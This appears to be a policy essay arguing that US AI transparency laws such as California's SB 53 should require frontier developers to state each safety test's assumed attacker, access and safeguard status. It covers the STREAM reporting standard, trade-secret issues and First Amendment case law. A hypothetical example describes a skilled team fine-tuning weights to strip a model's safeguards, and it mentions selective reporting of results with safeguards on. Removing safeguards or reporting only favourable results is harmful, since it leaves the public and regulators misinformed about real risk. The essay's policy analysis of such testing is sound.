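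The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the text. On 30 October, the government withheld all 30 records it had found, totaling 60 pages, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). The index of those records lists a seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. The exemptions the government claimed for it include one for classified information. This is surprising because a White House official defended the secrecy in August by saying the administration did not have to broadcast things just because they were unclassified. Seven pages could include a short list of required test conditions, but probably not a detailed reporting template.

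Participation may be less voluntary than the order suggests. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) notes that ten days after the order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that removed Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models from public access. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The Center, an advocacy group critical of the administration, infers that other developers will see the controls as a threat. That is plausible, and it would mean that federal officials examine most leading American models before release without a statutory right to do so.

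Federal secrecy could also reduce what other governments learn. A developer that received a classified score for its model could redact the score from its state reports, and from its Model Report too if national security law required that. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) lists as unanswered whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, a developer could face conflicting obligations when the European Commission demanded access to a model to evaluate it.

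SB 53's exception for federal contracts could create a similar problem in California. If an access agreement barred a developer from revealing how the government had tested its model, and the agreement counted as a contract, California could not require the developer to publish those details. The exception would not cover the developer's own tests unless the agreement restricted disclosure of those too.

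## Should the law name the assumptions that must be disclosed?

The law should probably name the assumptions that must be disclosed. It would take large developers little work to state the assumed attacker, access conditions and safeguard status beside each test result, and their findings would be much easier to check. American lawmakers would have to draft the rule carefully, because courts sometimes block laws that force companies to publish opinions. Even a well-drafted rule would not stop a developer from releasing a dangerous model that it had described accurately.

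### What a specific rule would add

A line on safeguard status would explain why two developers had reported scores of 3 and 22 for identical models. Developers' own policies won't make these disclosures consistent. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that companies' policies share many elements but differ in approach. For example, xAI and Magic rely heavily on numerical benchmarks, unlike most others. Requiring developers to disclose a set list of test conditions wouldn't remove those differences, but it would let readers see whether two scores came from similar tests.

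Enforcement would also be easier. The attorney general would only have to show that a required assumption is missing from the report, instead of arguing that a bare claim of "low risk" is misleading.

A rule that names the assumptions would also leave less room for broad reassurance. In *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues warn against publishing only the results obtained with safeguards on, and compare selective reporting to past corporate scandals, including Volkswagen's manipulation of its emissions tests. A company required to state its test conditions could still lie, but it would have to lie about a specific fact, which is riskier than leaving the fact out.

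### The Carnegie report

The overall approach of the Carnegie guide to SB 53 could support either a flexible rule or a specific one. Singer and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which lawmakers who act too early may entrench policies that don't work, while those who wait leave the public exposed. They respond with the "trust but verify" approach of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies verify their claims.

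Anyone who trusts companies to choose their own tests has a reason to oppose detailed testing rules. There is still a reason to require companies to disclose the test conditions, because officials need that information to check a score. Singer and colleagues also want California to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models, and evaluators would need it too.

One of the report's writers has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the confidential summaries on internal use. Another, Cuéllar, has joined Anthropic, which the law regulates.

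### The STREAM standard

STREAM, which McCaslin and colleagues published in August 2025, is much closer to a ready-made rule. It has 28 criteria for reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities and comes with a three-page template. The team consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies.

| Assumption | What STREAM asks for | What it leaves open |
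|---|---|---|
| Assumed attacker | The type of actor in each threat model | Money and time, although the sample answer includes a budget |
| Access conditions | The exact model version and how testers elicited its abilities | How the attacker would reach the model |
| Safeguard status | Which protections were active during the test | Little, and a separate item asks for results under other conditions |

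The sample answer describes a small group with no more than an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000, which is far more informative than "novice", the word OpenAI used in its September 2026 system card. STREAM also calls for a baseline, such as human experts' scores, and for the results that would prove the developer's conclusion wrong. The second of these resembles the EU Code's requirement to list the conditions that would undermine a justification.

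STREAM's scope is narrow. Version 1 doesn't fully cover studies that measure how much a model helps people, so it would not be enough for the invented example, in which a novice attempts 40 tasks. It also assesses only the reporting, so a developer could satisfy every criterion with a badly designed test, as long as the report let readers see the flaws.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied 23 of the criteria to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Eight criteria were each fully met by at least one report, and another eight were each partly met by at least one. No report met any of the remaining seven, which included full details of elicitation.

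Scores for individual tests were lower. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test of o3 but only 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic never met more than 11 of 23 for a single test, and Google DeepMind never met more than 5 of 19. Reed and colleagues graded the companies against STREAM, a standard they helped write, but they invited each company to dispute its grades. They also chose these reports for their unusual level of detail. The scores date from spring 2025 and shouldn't be taken as a measure of current practice.

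In one of their examples, the question format changed how two models compared on a virology test. OpenAI's o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% when they had to pick one correct answer. On a harder version that required every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Readers of OpenAI's report would have thought that the new model was no better at virology. A rule that required disclosure only of assumptions about the attacker, access and safeguards wouldn't have corrected them, because it wouldn't have covered the question format.

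### A sample clause

A legislature could add a clause like this to the rules on transparency reports:

> For each test that supports a finding about catastrophic risk, a large frontier developer shall state (a) the person or group the test represented, and their skill, budget and time; (b) how they accessed the model, and what tools, computing power and fine-tuning they could use; and (c) which safeguards were on. The developer shall also report any results it obtained on the same test under other conditions. If it did not set one of these conditions, it shall say so.

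In the invented example, the developer could comply by writing the following, with budgets and times that are also invented:

> The risk is low. A novice with two days, no budget and no tools beyond the public app completed 3 of 40 tasks with all safeguards on. The same novice completed 22 on a version without safeguards. A skilled team with two weeks and $20,000 of rented computing power fine-tuned the weights to remove the safeguards and completed 27.

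That disclosure is 59 words long. The developer can still call the risk low, but readers now know that the rating depends on the safeguards working and the weights staying private, and that nobody tested a skilled team on the public app.

The sentence about other conditions is the most important part of the clause. Without it, the developer could report only the score of 3 and accurately describe how it got that score. But a developer that must publish every result may decide not to run a test that could embarrass it, and the clause doesn't require any particular test. A legislature worried about this could require at least one test with the safeguards off, as the EU Code in effect does, though that would regulate testing as well as disclosure.

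### Could the details help attackers?

Disclosing some assumptions could encourage misuse. Safeguard status alone reveals little, but a criminal who learns that a team with $20,000 succeeded in two weeks may decide it is worth trying. McCaslin and colleagues call this an attention hazard.

The usual solution is to give the regulator a full version and the public a summary, as the EU Code does. Developers could then write "a small, well-funded team" in the public version and give officials the figures. Similarly, STREAM lets a company omit a sensitive detail without losing credit if it shares the detail with an independent party, such as a government AI security institute, which then vouches for it in the report. STREAM's approach would suit California, where developers don't routinely send officials the unredacted text.

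### Would the list go out of date?

A fixed test would soon be outdated, but a duty to describe a test's conditions should last longer, because someone has to choose the conditions for any test. The word "attacker" is the most likely problem, because in OpenAI's main cyber finding for GPT-6 Astra, the attacker was the model itself. The sample clause could deal with this by letting a developer name the model as the "person or group".

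Other changes will be harder to predict, so there is good reason to let an agency revise the list. New York's AI office probably has that power already. Earlier drafts of California's law gave the attorney general a related power, to make rules about the law's main definitions, but the final version replaced this with recommendations to the legislature, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that letting an agency make revisions would be even more necessary in a federal law. California passes hundreds of bills a year and can correct its mistakes, whereas Congress may take years to amend a law even when most members agree.

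### Would companies just fill in the form?

Many developers would probably state their assumptions in boilerplate. One could write "a novice with modest resources" in every report without thinking about who might misuse that model. McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent this by replacing vague prompts with concrete ones. For example, they ask what experience the question-writers had instead of how the developer created the test. The sample clause likewise calls for a budget and an amount of time, because readers can challenge a figure more easily than a word like "modest".

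Even a thoughtless answer has some value. If a developer pasted "all safeguards on" into ten reports, readers would learn that it never published a test of what its models could do without safeguards.

### Who would bear the cost?

*The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (2025), written by Perault and Ramaswamy for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argues that many state AI bills impose complex administrative processes whose costs fall largely outside the state and far outweigh the local benefits. The firm invests in AI startups, so it has an interest in lighter rules, but the concern is reasonable because small companies have fewer lawyers to read each new requirement.

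The sample clause avoids most of this burden by applying only to developers with over $500 million in revenue. Unlike smaller developers, they already have to summarize their assessments, and the staff who ran a test know which safeguards were on. When McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers, many criteria took only a few sentences. Extending the clause to smaller developers would impose a larger burden.

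### Would trade secrets leak?

The closest legal dispute concerns AB 2013, a California law that requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data. xAI sued to block the law, arguing that it forced the company to reveal trade secrets in violation of the Fifth Amendment (Sokhansanj, 2026, *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*).

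In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued. According to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026), the judge criticized xAI for relying on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. A company with specific evidence of harm might do better.

Test conditions should usually be less sensitive than training data. A rival learns almost nothing commercially useful from knowing that a model was tested with its filters off. It might learn something from the exact software and prompts that testers used to get the best performance from a model, but the sample clause would require developers to disclose only what tools were available. The state laws already let developers redact trade secrets.

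### The free-speech objection

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak as well as its power to silence them. The most relevant precedent in California is *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers the state. The case concerned AB 587, which required large social media companies to report to the attorney general twice a year. They had to state whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech, disinformation and foreign political interference, and what they did about posts in each one. A company that materially omitted required information could owe up to $15,000 per violation per day.

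The result depended on which of three tests the court applied:

- *Strict scrutiny* is the usual test when a law dictates the content of non-commercial speech. The state must have a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored law, and it rarely wins.
- *Intermediate scrutiny* applies to most regulation of commercial speech, such as advertising.
- The *Zauderer* test, named after a 1985 Supreme Court case, applies to compelled commercial speech that is "purely factual and uncontroversial". It is much easier for the state to pass.

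The trial judge applied *Zauderer* and upheld the reporting requirement for the time being. The Ninth Circuit reversed and applied strict scrutiny, reasoning that the reports were not advertisements, did not propose a sale, and would make companies reveal their opinions on politically divisive subjects. California replied that the law was only a transparency measure. The court answered that the relevant question was "transparency into what?", and it was not persuaded by the fact that a company without a policy could report that it had none. California did not argue that the law could survive strict scrutiny.

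Opponents of disclosure laws welcomed the decision, which AEI's *Transparently Unconstitutional* (2024) called an important First Amendment victory. The objection could matter in New York too. Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California’s Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)* (2024) notes that the decision in *Volokh v. James*, then on appeal to the Second Circuit, had also applied strict scrutiny to a law on how online platforms moderate content.

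However, the Ninth Circuit didn't rule on some factual requirements, including a duty to describe how automated systems enforce a platform's rules. It also suggested that a state might find a narrower way to inform consumers, such as requiring companies to disclose a sample of removed posts without explaining the removals. The court didn't decide whether such a law would be constitutional, but the example suggests it saw a difference between a company reporting what it did and explaining what it believes.

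### Later rulings on disclosure

xAI's case against AB 2013 also includes a First Amendment claim, so the March 2026 ruling is an early sign of how courts may treat AI disclosure laws. It is encouraging for the states but not conclusive. Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* stresses that the judge did not find the law constitutional, only that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, according to IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta*. In a brief supporting the state on the speech claim, the Knight First Amendment Institute argued that governments should have substantial leeway to require accurate and useful information about commercial products.

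Two California climate laws offer a closer comparison. SB 253 requires large companies to report their greenhouse gas emissions, and SB 261 requires them to report their climate-related financial risks. A district court applied *Zauderer* to the emissions data and intermediate scrutiny to the risk reports, according to Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit’s January 9, 2026 Hearing on SB 261*. The Ninth Circuit then paused the risk-report law but let the emissions law proceed.

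The one-page order gave no reasons, as the law firm O'Melveny notes, so it does not show that the judges thought numbers were safer than narratives. The risk reports also had the earlier deadline, which may have made them more urgent. The oral argument in January 2026 is better evidence of what concerned the judges. According to FBT Gibbons' *After Ninth Circuit's SB 261 Oral Argument*, the panel explored how to distinguish standardized factual data from a narrative that depends on the company's judgment.

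### Test conditions as facts

If courts draw that line, the wording of a disclosure rule will matter a great deal.

| What the law makes a developer state | How a court might see it |
|---|---|
| "The filters were off during this test" | A fact about a test |
| "The testers were biology undergraduates with two days" | A fact about a test |
| "We expect only novices to misuse this model" | A prediction, and partly an opinion |
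| "The model poses a low catastrophic risk" | An opinion on a disputed question |

The sample clause requires the developer to state whom a test represented, rather than whom it expects to misuse the model, so the answers should resemble the first two rows. SB 53 already requires a summary of the developer's assessment of catastrophic risk, which is closer to the last row. A court that upheld the existing law would therefore probably uphold the clause. A court might even uphold the clause and strike down the summary requirement.

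A required warning would be more vulnerable to legal challenge. In *National Association of Wheat Growers v. Bonta* (2023), the Ninth Circuit blocked a cancer warning for the weedkiller glyphosate, largely because scientists disagreed about whether it caused cancer. Experts also disagree about how dangerous AI models are, but they should not disagree about whether a filter was on.

The clause is still vulnerable because *Zauderer* covers only commercial speech. A system card describes a particular product, and customers may care about its safety, but it isn't an advertisement. The Ninth Circuit has treated warnings on retail products as commercial speech, but in *X Corp.* it rejected the idea that every disclosure about a business's activities qualifies. If a court decided that risk reports were not commercial, even a requirement to disclose a plain fact might face strict scrutiny. The state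 would argue that preventing mass deaths is a compelling interest and that requiring three facts is a narrow way to serve it. That argument is respectable, but states rarely win under strict scrutiny.

Giving the information only to officials might not solve the problem, since the reports in *X Corp.* also went to the attorney general. Legislators could limit the damage by making each part of the clause severable, so that if a court rejected the part about attackers, the duty to disclose safeguard status could survive.

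### The case for keeping the law flexible

Defenders of the current laws can point out that flexibility has produced useful disclosures, such as Anthropic's and OpenAI's notes on safeguards. If the law named three assumptions, companies' lawyers might advise against disclosing anything more.

Developers also sometimes improve a test by departing from the standard version. OpenAI changed a multiple-choice test of laboratory protocols to open-ended questions to make it harder and more realistic, and Reed and colleagues praised how clearly OpenAI explained the change. A regulator that prescribed the test itself could have prevented the change.

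These are good reasons not to prescribe tests or attackers. They are weaker objections to the sample clause, which lets a developer run any test under any conditions as long as it describes those conditions. The American Enterprise Institute's point that technology changes faster than prescriptive rules also applies mainly to rules on conduct. The risk that developers will disclose only what the list requires is more serious, and a clause encouraging further disclosure, like California's, probably wouldn't reduce it much.

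### Critics who want safety duties

Other critics think disclosure is too weak, however specific it is. Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* (2026) points out that SB 53 doesn't stop a developer from releasing a model that fails its own safety tests. The vetoed SB 1047 would have prohibited some releases. It would also have required annual outside audits and the ability to shut models down completely, according to the law firm ZwillGen.

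Americans for Responsible Innovation similarly argues that nothing in SB 53 prevents a company from announcing that it does "essentially nothing" about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant. The law also doesn't require a company that finds a substantial risk in a deployed model to reduce it. The sample clause wouldn't change either of these things. The developer in the example could publish all 59 words, decide that a score of 22 was acceptable, and release the model with filters that anyone could get past.

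But a safety duty would need the same information. A law that banned models capable of guiding a novice through making a weapon would have to define "novice" and specify whether safeguards should be on during testing, or developers would decide both for themselves. Disclosed test conditions would also help legislators decide where to set such a limit. The danger is that legislators pass a disclosure rule and treat the problem as solved.

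California's government is considering further requirements. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to develop recommendations, due in mid-November, on mandatory independent verification, auditors working inside companies, and kill switches. Moses expects any binding safety requirement to face federal opposition but thinks AI companies might support a well-written one.
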